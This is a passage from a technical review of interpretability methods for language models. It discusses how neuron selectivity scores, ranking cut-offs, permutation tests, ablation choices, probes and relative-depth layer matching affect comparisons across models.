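A selectivity score that ignores scale can be high for a neuron that separates two conditions perfectly but contributes almost nothing to the model's output. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most class-selective units from a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, did less damage than removing random ones.

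Both findings may partly reflect the use of a ratio of means to score selectivity. This ratio gives high scores to nearly silent units, and removing such units would do little harm. The results are therefore a good argument against using the ratio alone, but weaker evidence that selective neurons in general are unimportant.

Evidence from language models points the other way. When Siam and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of neurons with the highest standardised differences for the target task, performance collapsed completely. Removing the 10% with the lowest scores reduced the 7B maths model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%.

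*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared each set of selected neurons with a control set of equally many random neurons from the same layers, shifted by the same number of standard deviations. Loss in the target language rose by 1.198 for the selected neurons and 0.013 for the random ones. The overlap method had therefore found neurons with a large effect without using their activation magnitude. However, neurons shifted by the same number of standard deviations may still change the residual stream by different amounts, so some of the gap could come from larger contributions by the selected neurons.

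It seems best to report magnitude separately, as the raw difference times the output norm, divided by the length of the residual stream. The product was 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If the residual stream has a length of 100 in A's model and 10 in B's, the shares are 0.5% and 6%. The nearly silent neuron with a $d$ of 3 would have a share close to zero unless its up branch or output vector were very large.

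Scoring selectivity and magnitude separately makes it possible to require that a neuron be selective and that its contribution be large enough to matter. If the two were multiplied into a single score, a large contribution could make up for weak selectivity, as it can with energy distance.

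## Where to cut the ranking, and how ablation checks the choice

A selectivity score ranks neurons, but researchers still have to decide where to cut the ranking. With LAPE's usual cut-off of 1%, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports 4,587 language neurons each in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, and 3,962 in SmolLM3-3B. The first two counts match because those models have the same total number of neurons, and the third is lower because SmolLM3-3B has fewer.

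### Three cut-offs on two invented models

Suppose a narrow model has 100,000 neurons, of which 2,000 respond to a role with a true standardised difference $d$ of 1. A wide model has 400,000 neurons, none of which responds to the role. Researchers run $n$ prompts with the role and $n$ without it through each model, average each neuron's activation over each prompt and estimate $d$. Because the two sets of prompts differ by chance, the estimates for unresponsive neurons scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.14 for $n = 100$ and 0.32 for $n = 20$.

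| Selection cut-off | Narrow model (2,000 selective neurons) | Wide model (none) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $d$ beyond ±0.5, 100 prompts per condition | about 2,050 | about 200 |
| $d$ beyond ±0.5, 20 prompts per condition | about 14,000 | about 49,000 |
| Test against shuffled labels, 100 prompts | about 1,900 | 0 |
| Test against shuffled labels, 20 prompts | almost none | 0 |

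The fixed share selects four times as many neurons in the model where no neurons respond to the role as in the other model, while the fixed number selects the same number in both. Both rules are still useful for choosing sets of a given size to ablate.

The absolute cut-off ranks the models correctly with 100 prompts but not with 20, where most scores above 0.5 are due to chance. Its results also depend on the score's scale and, for $d$, on whether the standard deviation is calculated over tokens or prompts.

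A fixed share can also hide large differences between real models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences in seven models and took the 1% of each model's residual coordinates that best separated the two. Setting these to zero lowered the models' accuracy at recognising the grammatical sentence by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates. But the drop was only 0.8 points in DeepSeek and 20.9 in Gemma.

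Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B v0.3 had the largest drops. These two models also broke down when Owen and colleagues set their massive activations to zero, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammar. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that replacing the selected coordinates with their means still did more damage than replacing random ones, so massive activations are unlikely to explain all of it.

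### Shuffled role labels

To find out how many neurons chance alone would select, researchers can assign the role labels to the prompts at random, recompute every score and repeat this many times. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent 75 social roles, gives the usual formula for the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + B}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score with the real labels, $T_{\text{null}}$ is the score after a shuffle, and $B$ is the number of shuffles. That study used 20,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00005.

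This is far too large for testing every neuron separately. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single neurons that respond to one concept in models of tabular data, multiplies its p-values by twice the number of neuron–concept pairs. For ten roles and the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, this factor would be about 9 million. A neuron would need an uncorrected p-value of about 0.000000005 to pass at the 5% level, which would take more than 180 million shuffles.

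*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle. In the invented example, if the neurons are independent, the top shuffled score exceeds about 0.74 in the narrow model and 0.77 in the wide one only 5% of the time, so the threshold hardly depends on width. With 20 prompts per condition, however, it rises to around 2 and excludes nearly all of the 2,000 real neurons. Finding no significant neurons may therefore mean only that there were too few prompts.

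That paper scored neurons by the raw difference because z-scores were larger under random labels than under real ones. But the raw difference depends on activation scale, so the neurons with the largest values set the threshold for all the others. A standardised score with a floor on the standard deviation seems safer.

Subtracting the shuffled count from the observed count is more useful than a strict test for comparing models. In the example with 100 prompts, shuffling leaves about 50 neurons beyond ±0.5 in the narrow model and 200 in the wide one. Subtracting these gives roughly 2,000 and 0. With 20 prompts, the same calculation gives about 1,600 and 0, which is still the right order. Subtraction estimates how many neurons are selective but doesn't identify them. Real neurons are correlated, so the shuffled count can vary a lot from one shuffle to the next, and researchers should report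 that variation.

Tokens from one prompt are not independent, so each shuffle should relabel whole prompts rather than single tokens. If the same question appears with and without the role, the two versions should swap labels, as in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which requires at least eight such pairs. That paper also repeats its whole selection procedure, with the same settings, after every shuffle. This can change how strong the evidence looks. *The Granularity Axis* looked for a direction in activation space that orders social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the order was strong when the direction stayed fixed and only the labels changed, but weaker when each shuffle also rebuilt the direction.

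Selected neurons also look more selective in the data used to select them than in new data. In the wide model with 100 prompts, the top 1% have a $d$ of at least 0.37 in either direction, but their average $d$ on new prompts would be zero. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this drop for neurons selective for concepts such as Paris or Einstein. In a representative model, the standardised difference fell from about 6 to about 2 on held-out data, and several concepts scored lower than made-up ones.

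Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked their selection by repeating it on two halves of the data. Between 63% and 95% of the selected coordinates were the same in both halves, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. With random labels on grammatical sentences, the rule still selected 1% of the coordinates, but only 1.03% of these were the same in both halves, about what chance would give. This is good evidence that the original selection wasn't just noise, but it doesn't rule out a confound that accompanies the real labels, such as a difference in prompt length, because the confound would recur in both halves.

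### Quotas per layer and per role

The share of neurons to keep can be set for the whole model or for each layer, and the two rules spread the selected neurons differently across layers. The table shows where two methods found single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with a whole-model cut-off, and what a quota of 1% per layer (143 neurons) would give.

| Layers | LAPE, whole model | Overlap method, whole model | Any score, 1% of each layer |
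|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 180 | 136 | 715 |
| 5–14 | 202 | 69 | 1,430 |
| 15–26 | 1,979 | 802 | 1,716 |
| 27–31 | 2,226 | 1,965 | 715 |

The last five layers contain 49% of the neurons LAPE selected and 66% of those the overlap method selected. Under the quota they would contain 16%, which is their share of the layers. The quota would also select seven times as many neurons in layers 5 to 14 as LAPE did, and most of these would fail the whole-model cut-off.

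The whole-model profile is meaningful only if the score is comparable between layers. Multiplying a neuron's values by a positive constant changes neither of these two scores, and late layers have the most language neurons under both scores, so the broad profile is fairly credible.

Setting a quota of neurons for each role causes a similar distortion. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that an earlier ranking algorithm gave every label the same number of places. If ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B, the top ten will contain five for each label, so three irrelevant neurons will rank above five relevant ones.

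### Larger sets are less selective

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* varied the share of neurons that its overlap method admits, and gave LAPE the same number of neurons each time. Selectivity, which is again the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others, fell steadily as the share grew from 0.2% to 1% in both Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The study then extended the sweep in SmolLM3:

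| Share admitted | Neurons | Increase in loss, target languages | Selectivity, overlap method | Selectivity, LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3,885 | 0.403 | 145.8 | 10.3 |
| 3% | 7,336 | 0.322 | 88.7 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 12,444 | 0.294 | 69.4 | 8.1 |

The overlap method lost more than half its selectivity when the cut-off rose from 1.5% to 5%. If one group studied a model at 1.5% and another studied a different model at 5%, they could find a twofold difference caused entirely by the cut-off.

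Removing more neurons did less damage to the target languages on average because the larger sets include more neurons that respond to groups of languages. The number of groups rose from 13 to 33, and each counts equally in the average, but removing the neurons for most of the new groups had little effect. For neurons specific to one language, damage rose from 1.47 to 1.64 over the same range.

Dividing the damage by the number of neurons doesn't make sets of different sizes comparable. If the highest-ranked neurons matter most, a smaller set looks better per neuron because it leaves out more of the lower-ranked ones. The study's main reported advantage over LAPE, 4.9 times the damage per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, compares 2,972 neurons with 4,587. The sweep is more convincing because it compares equal numbers of neurons, and the overlap method is still 4 to 8 times as selective as LAPE in that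 model.

The 989 neurons that both methods selected in Llama-3.1-8B had a selectivity of 203, compared with 75 for the 1,983 that only the overlap method selected and 5 for the 3,598 that only LAPE selected. The shared set is also the smallest, which complicates the case for using agreement between the methods as a cut-off.

When models differ in width, ablation cannot remove both the same number and the same share of neurons from each. In the example, 4,000 neurons are 4% of the narrow model and 1% of the wide one. Plotting the effect of ablation over several set sizes, with random sets of the same sizes for comparison, is therefore more informative than using any single cut-off.

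### Zero or the other condition's mean

Ablation has its own problem with scale. If researchers replace a neuron's gate activation $a_j$ with another value $a'_j$, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream changes by

$$(a'_j - a_j)\,u_j\,v_j$$

where $u_j$ is the neuron's up branch and $v_j$ its output vector. The damage therefore depends on how far the replacement is from the neuron's usual value, as well as on what the neuron does. These are the results for the overlap method's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia:

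| Target language | Average activation in it | Average in the others | Increase in loss with zero | Increase in loss with the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08 | −0.02 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
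| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

The gap is widest for the English neurons. Zeroing hardly changes their activations, but setting them to the average for the other languages shifts them by 1.6 standard deviations and does 133 times as much damage as zeroing.

The Spanish result is harder to explain. The average for the other languages is almost exactly zero, so the two replacements should have nearly the same effect, but one does 11 times as much damage as the other. About 2% of the Spanish neurons have negative averages on Spanish text. If these neurons are strongly positive in other languages, they could account for much of the gap, but we can't confirm this from the averages.

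Zeroing a neuron removes its whole contribution, including any constant part that the rest of the model relies on. Replacing its value with the other condition's mean removes only the average difference between the conditions, which is closer to what a role comparison is meant to measure. Reporting both would still be best.

The same issue may affect how neurons are ranked. Wu and colleagues looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models from five families, using the score $|a\,\partial L/\partial a|$, where $L$ is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the activation $a$ became zero. A neuron whose activation is close to zero on English text gets a low score for English, even if moving its activation away from zero would greatly increase the loss.

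Wu and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in 17 models. Zeroing the Chinese neurons impaired the models' Chinese significantly more than their English in all 17, while zeroing the English neurons had a reliably selective effect in only five. They also ranked neurons by the difference in activation size in nine models, and the effect was then significant in seven of them for each language. A claim that English has no neurons of its own would therefore depend on the ranking, and possibly on the value that replaces the neurons' activations.

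### Moving random neurons equally far

The damage from ablation is very unlikely to result from the size of the activation change alone. Replacing a neuron's activation with the other languages' mean changes it most when the languages differ most, and the overlap method selects neurons because they differ. But in the previous section's control, ablating random neurons whose activations changed equally, by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations depending on the language, did only about 1% as much damage.

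Ablating the random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also damaged the other languages as much as the target language, so the effect wasn't selective. Halving the moves reduced the increase in loss from 0.013 to 0.006. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating random neurons increased loss by 0.010, while ablating selected ones increased it by 1.395.

A stricter control would also match the length of the change in the residual stream, $|a'_j - a_j|\,|u_j|\,\lVert v_j \rVert$.

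### Good rankings and good probes

Many researchers check a ranking with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations, instead of an ablation. If the probe does well with only the top 50 neurons, the ranking seems good. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this test mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

They ranked the 768 residual coordinates of multilingual BERT in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by repeatedly adding whichever coordinate most helped a probe that assumes normal distributions, and, without a probe, by summing the absolute differences between class means. They then trained both probes on the top coordinates from each ranking, as well as from random and reversed rankings, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

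In roughly half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other with its best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate partly because it memorised which words had which label. The linear probe also did better on small sets with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. If a probe predicts a role more accurately from the top 50 neurons of one model than from those of another, the first model's activations may just suit the probe better. Comparing each result with the same probe's accuracy on random neurons from the same model would help to separate this effect from the selectivity of the top neurons.

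Finding information with a probe also doesn't show whether the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's predictions. Shifting coordinates towards another class changed the predictions much more. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 coordinates made 49% of predictions wrong, while zeroing the same 50 made only 1% wrong. Most of the errors from shifting (37% of all predictions) were the right word with the wrong gender.

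Scale also complicates this comparison, because the shifting test moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its class means. The top-ranked coordinate moved by eight times that difference, far beyond its normal change. The probe-free ranking orders coordinates by the same raw difference, so it selects those that the test moves furthest. It usually did best in this test on multilingual BERT, and Antverg and Belinkov took this as evidence that it finds coordinates the model uses. They may be right, but their conclusion needs a control that matches the size of the moves.

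### A test on semantic roles

Griffiths and Musolesi selected and ablated neurons for semantic roles, and found that removing agent neurons hurt small models and helped larger ones. They trained four GPT-style models with 2 to 8 layers on Wikipedia text. The models then answered questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the answer in a sentence. The score was F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

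They froze the transformer layers and trained only the token embeddings and a small output layer to find out how much the models had learned from ordinary text. F1 was 36.4% in the smallest model and 44.7% in the largest, compared with 24.2% and 26.1% when the frozen layers were random. In a stricter version, they also froze all the embeddings except that of the separator between question and sentence. The advantage over random layers disappeared in the two smaller models and shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger ones, both still statistically significant. Pre-training therefore produces some role information, but much of the original gap depended on the trained embeddings.

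For the ablations, they used the neurons with the largest loadings on the principal components that separated the roles, up to 20 per layer. A loading is the weight of a neuron in a component, and it depends on scale because the first component is the direction $w$ with the greatest variance:

$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j w_j n_j\Big)$$

If neurons A and B from the earlier example were in one layer and otherwise independent, the first component would have a loading of 1.00 on A and 0.004 on B, although B separates the conditions far better. The loadings would be equal if each neuron were first divided by its standard deviation. Without this step, B would dominate the second component, but in a layer with thousands of neurons, those with small values dominate only the last components, so an analysis that keeps only the leading components would miss them.

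Griffiths and Musolesi set the selected neurons' weights to zero in the pre-trained model, then trained it on the questions and measured F1 for the relevant role. The middle columns show the 20-neuron limit as a share of a layer.

| Model | Neurons per layer | 20 neurons as a share | Agent F1 without agent neurons | Time F1 without time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 | 3.9% | −2.9 points | −2.4 points |
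| Small | 1,024 | 2.0% | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Base | 2,048 | 1.0% | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Medium | 3,072 | 0.7% | +14.4 | −4.9 |

They conclude that time neurons matter at every scale, while agent neurons begin to interfere in larger models. Removing location neurons changed nothing, and removing manner neurons either left F1 unchanged or raised it by 3.8 points.

These results come from a single training run for each model and role, and the differences are mostly tiny. All the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 examples containing 104 agents and 41 time expressions. If that was the test set, the drops for time amount to one or two examples in each model, and the first three changes for agents amount to two or three examples.

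The gain of 14.4 points would be 15 examples, which is harder to dismiss. But the Medium model's agent F1 was 9.6% before the ablation, and its overall F1 on this test set was 5.4%, far below the 65.8% it reached on the full validation set after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also trained again after the ablation, so the improvement could come from a luckier training run. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would test this.

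The replications on GPT-2 and Pythia are better evidence because they used five seeds and included random neurons as a control. They also zeroed the neurons after training the output layer, so the model couldn't adapt to the ablation.

| Model | Agent F1 without agent neurons | Agent F1 without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
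| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

In both families, the effect shrinks towards zero as models grow. The +0.5 result is well within its uncertainty, so it isn't clear evidence of a reversal. The limit of 20 neurons per layer may contribute to the shrinking, because 20 neurons are a smaller share of a wider layer. But the limit can't fully explain the results, because removing time neurons in GPT-2 did more damage in the larger model (−3.9 points) than in the smaller one (−0.5).

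The limit may also partly explain why the agent neurons found were concentrated in layers 0 and 1. In the Small model, neurons for a "quantity" label filled most of the 20 places throughout the network, so an agent neuron in a later layer could have been left out because quantity neurons had larger loadings.

Griffiths and Musolesi also ablated whole attention and MLP blocks, and concluded that larger models spread role information more widely. The number of blocks that accounted for 80% of the total effect rose from 2.3 in the Tiny model to 7.3 in the Medium model. But the Tiny model has 4 blocks and the Medium model has 16, so the share of blocks fell from 58% to 46%. Their conclusion therefore holds for the number of blocks, but as a share of all blocks the effect is more concentrated in the larger model.

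## Matching layers by relative depth

In the Griffiths and Musolesi study, role information looked more spread out in larger models when measured by the number of blocks, but more concentrated when measured by the share of blocks. Any comparison between models of different depths requires choosing between these measures. Relative depth, the usual choice, assumes that a deep model goes through the same steps as a shallow one and spends proportionally more layers on each. The evidence supports this as a rough guide, but some recognisable events occur at relative depths that differ between models by 10 percentage points or more.

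### Conventions

Let $L$ be the number of layers and $l$ a layer's number. Some studies define relative depth as $l/L$ and others as $l/(L-1)$, and $l$ can start at 0 or 1. One can also treat each layer as an interval and use its midpoint. The table applies four conventions to a 12-layer and a 32-layer model. The last column gives the layer of the 32-layer model closest in relative depth to the fourth layer of the 12-layer model.

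| Convention | First layer, 12 / 32 | Last layer, 12 / 32 | Fourth layer of 12 | Closest layer of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l/L$, counting from 0 | 0% / 0% | 92% / 97% | 25% | 9th |
| $l/L$, counting from 1 | 8% / 3% | 100% / 100% | 33% | 11th |
| $l/(L-1)$, counting from 0 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 27% | 9th |
| $(l+\tfrac12)/L$, counting from 0 | 4% / 2% | 96% / 98% | 29% | 10th |

Changing the convention for relative depth can shift the matched layer by up to two. Mixing conventions causes larger depth errors in shallow models, because one layer is 8 percentage points of depth in the 12-layer model and 3 in the deeper one.

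The token embedding is another source of such errors. The residual stream has $L+1$ states, one before the first layer and one after each layer, and common software returns all of them with the embedding as entry 0. Entry 8 is then the output of the eighth layer, but the neurons in "layer 8" belong to the ninth if layers are numbered from 0, as they usually are. For residual coordinates, it makes sense to put the embedding at relative depth 0 and the final state at 1. Neurons are inside a layer, so the layer's midpoint suits them better.

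Even the final state is ambiguous, because it can mean the state before or after the last normalisation, which models apply before making a prediction. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) counts depth in functional units such as transformer blocks. It warns that its values at depth 1 may differ from those in its main comparison, which uses a state one normalisation step away.

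### What binning does to the counts

Researchers often group layers into bins to compare depth profiles. Suppose every layer of both models has exactly ten selective neurons, so both profiles are flat. With four equal bins and $l/L$ counted from 1, a layer at exactly 25% falls into the second bin, and the counts come out like this:

| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
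| 12 layers | 20 (17%) | 30 (25%) | 30 (25%) | 40 (33%) |
| 32 layers | 70 (22%) | 80 (25%) | 80 (25%) | 90 (28%) |

The shallow model now seems to have twice as many selective neurons in its last quarter as in its first. Numbering the layers from 0 would put three layers in each quarter of the shallow model and eight in each quarter of the deeper one, and both profiles would be flat again.

Dravid and colleagues use $l/(L-1)$ and 12 bins, and report the share of matched neurons in each. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, four bins contain two layers and eight contain three. Even if matched neurons were spread evenly across layers, each bin's share would be about 6% or 9%, so differences of that size between neighbouring bins are not evidence of a change with depth. Dividing the number of selective neurons in each bin by the total number of neurons there removes this problem, and also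 corrects for differences in model width. The number of bins should not exceed the number of layers in the shallowest model, or some bins will be empty.

### Evidence that stages scale with depth

The most direct test comes from Csordás and colleagues, who asked whether a deeper model does new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more layers. They took Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 48. The two models share a tokeniser, so their tokens line up. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ that predicts the large model's residual stream at layer $l$ from the small model's at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

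$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}}\rVert}$$

The lowest errors formed a diagonal, meaning that layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Layer 14 of the small model would correspond to layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model is more likely to be a stretched version of the small one than to do entirely new computations.

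A band from corner to corner of the heat map was likely even if layers did not match by relative depth, because both residual streams start from embeddings of the same tokens, end in predictions of the same next token and change gradually in between. The evidence for relative depth is that the band looked straight, but the heat map covers only one pair of models from one family. The test also compares residual streams, which accumulate the outputs of all earlier layers, so it gives only indirect evidence about where a particular kind of neuron sits.

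Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared three families: GPT-2 with 12 to 48 layers, and Pythia and Phi with 24 or 32. They ran a million tokens of text through the models, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also tracked how local the attention was, how close each layer's state was to the final prediction, and how many neurons of certain types each layer had. From this they proposed four stages:

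| Stage | What happens | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Pieces of words combine into whole words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the predictions; attention is local |
| Feature engineering | The model builds up information about the context | Little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Many neurons push towards plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear around the middle and peak near 85% |
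| Residual sharpening | The model removes features it no longer needs | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

A prediction neuron's output vector strongly raises the probability of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron's strongly lowers it. Both types can be identified from the weights alone, without an activation threshold. Prediction neurons emerged near the midpoint in all 11 models. Because the models differ fourfold in depth, this is good evidence for matching layers by relative depth in the second half of the network. The number of prediction neurons was much less consistent, with a density five to eight times higher in Phi models than in GPT-2 models.

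Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. All three families also use plain GELU MLPs, so the result may not carry over unchanged to gated models. In their tests, swapping a middle layer with a neighbour usually did little harm, so it may not matter whether a neuron is in layer 15 or 16 of such a model. Order mattered a great deal for the first layer and for Pythia's last layer.

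### Later tests

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the transition between the two halves in Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They located it in three ways. The first is the point where layers stop mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and start strengthening it, which they detect from the sign of the cosine between a layer's output and the stream. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to get an early prediction. One finds where the distance from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and the other where the top five tokens begin to overlap with the final ones. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding:

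| Model | Layers | Erasing turns to strengthening | Distance halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays stable with size by the first measure and rises mildly by the others. The first column supports matching layers by relative depth. A fixed layer number would have put the 32B model's transition at about 27% of its depth, but it was at 69%.

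The second column is a problem for matching by relative depth. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so relative depth matches them layer for layer, yet the distance halves four layers later in the 7B model. The measures can also be erratic. In a 1.5B model trained to reason at length, the distance halves at 75% depth on HellaSwag, 7% on grade-school maths and 89% on competition maths. The paper describes its measures as somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens.

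*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 207 pairs of models from different families, after mapping their activations into a space based on the models' derivatives. Similarity between layers at the same relative depth rose from 0.50 at the first block to about 0.78 between 60% and 87% of depth. Late layers matched this way are therefore quite alike, but these results don't show whether pairing the layers differently would have been better.

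*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) let the pairing vary by reconstructing each layer of one model from a mix of the other model's layers, with learned weights. Much of the weight fell on layers at similar relative depths, but the correspondence curved away from equal relative depth around the middle of the network, especially when the two models had different depths. Pairs that included Gemma performed worse and had less clear correspondences, which is more relevant to work across model families. Relative depth is a reasonable starting point, but it is least accurate when the models differ in depth, which is when a depth correction is needed.

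### Where massive activations begin and end

Massive activations provide a fairly precise check on matching by relative depth, because one or two early blocks introduce them and one or a few late blocks remove them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list these blocks for several models. They count each layer's attention and MLP blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and block 4 is the MLP of the second layer.

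| Model | Blocks | Begin at block | Relative depth | End at block | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 6% | 62 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8 and 10 | 14% and 18% | 54 and 55 | 96% and 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 10% | 90, 92, 94 and 95 | 94% to 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 19% | 70 and 72 | 97% and 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 18% | 79 | 99% |

Massive activations begin three times as deep in Qwen3 8B as in Llama 2 7B, in relative terms. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the layer number predicts the start better than relative depth does. Block 10 is in layer 5, and both models have their last step up there, although one has 28 layers and the other 48. Proportional scaling would have put it in about layer 9 of the larger model. (Both Qwen3 models step up in layer 7, but with 36 and 40 layers they are too similar in depth to separate the two rules.)

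The end is always within the last four layers. So the start seems to depend on the number of layers from the bottom and the end on the number from the top, while the length of the middle varies with the model's depth. A single linear mapping between layers can't describe this whole pattern, although it causes no problems near the end.

The table shows only that one recognisable event, the onset of massive activations, can differ by 13 percentage points in relative depth between two ordinary models. It doesn't show that role processing also starts three times as deep in Qwen3 8B, because massive activations may have little to do with roles, and differences in training could move them without moving anything else.

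Early language processing may also need a fixed number of layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced how Llama 2 7B joins the pieces of an English word and located the process in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's embedding. A step that takes one layer would occupy 3% of this model's layers but 8% of a 12-layer model's.

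Relative depth may also be misleading for the agent neurons that Griffiths and Musolesi found mostly in layers 0 and 1, regardless of model size. It would make these neurons appear closer to the input in deeper models, even though they are in the same layers.

### Depth profiles of selective neurons

Relative depth is easiest to use when selective neurons are concentrated in one range of layers. In Llama 3 8B, Harada and Hamada found that the 1,000 most selective neurons for each Big Five trait were concentrated in two ranges, layers 6–11 and 16–19, or roughly 19–38% and 50–63% of the model's depth. Neurons for agreeableness were already common in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness became common later. With only 60 questionnaire items, many of the neurons may have been selected by chance, but chance alone would tend to spread them evenly over the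 layers.

Probe accuracy for the trait follows a different curve across depth. In all four of the larger models tested, accuracy rose sharply until about 20% of depth and then stayed high. These models have 28 or 32 layers, so 20% is around layer 6 in each, and their curves would agree just as well if matched by layer number. Gemma 2B, with 18 layers, had a similar curve to the larger Gemma, which is slightly better evidence for matching by relative depth.

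Harada and Hamada contrast this early rise with other work that finds persona differences mostly in later layers. They suggest that recognising which trait a statement describes happens in earlier layers than answering in character. If so, "personality neurons" could appear to be at different depths in two models because one study had its model classify statements and the other had its model play a role.

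Probe performance can have two peaks across the layers of a large model, where small models have one. Probes for the relation between two words work best in layers 8–12 of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80, they work best in layers 12–16 and again in layers 25–33, with a dip in between. Probes for four-word analogies have a similar double peak in the 70B model. Qwen2.5 72B, also with 80 layers, has the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, does not.

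The small model has one peak, at 29–43% of depth, and the large model has two, at 15–20% and 31–41%. It is unclear which of the two corresponds to the small model's peak, because matching by relative depth would pick the second and matching by layer number would pick the first. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a test that could decide such cases. If a concept has a shallow and a deep region in both models, then after a rotation aligns the two spaces, the shallow regions should resemble each other more than either resembles the other model's deep region. The paper leaves this test to later work.

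The neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched between Pythia and OPT don't have a common depth profile either. They were spread over many depth bins in Pythia, though some models, such as Pythia-6.9B, had more of them in early layers. Dravid and colleagues use this mainly to check that the matches don't all come from one part of the network, which is reasonable.

The matching ignores layers, so matched neurons can be at different relative depths. Plotting each neuron's relative depth against its partner's, using the same data, would show whether similar neurons sit at similar relative depths. This would be more useful than the published profile, which gives the depth in Pythia only. Two models could have identical profiles even if most partners were at different depths.

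### Matching layers by similarity

Instead of assuming a map, researchers can estimate one from the activations. A simple method compares which texts each layer treats as similar:

1. Run the same $N$ texts through both models and take one vector per text from each layer, leaving out spike tokens.
2. For each text $t$, find the ten texts with the most similar vectors at layer $l$ of the first model, and call this set $A_l(t)$. Do the same at layer $m$ of the second model to get $B_m(t)$.
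3. Calculate the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

$$s(l, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{|A_l(t) \cap B_m(t)|}{10}$$

4. Match each layer $l$ to the layer $m$ with the highest $s(l, m)$.

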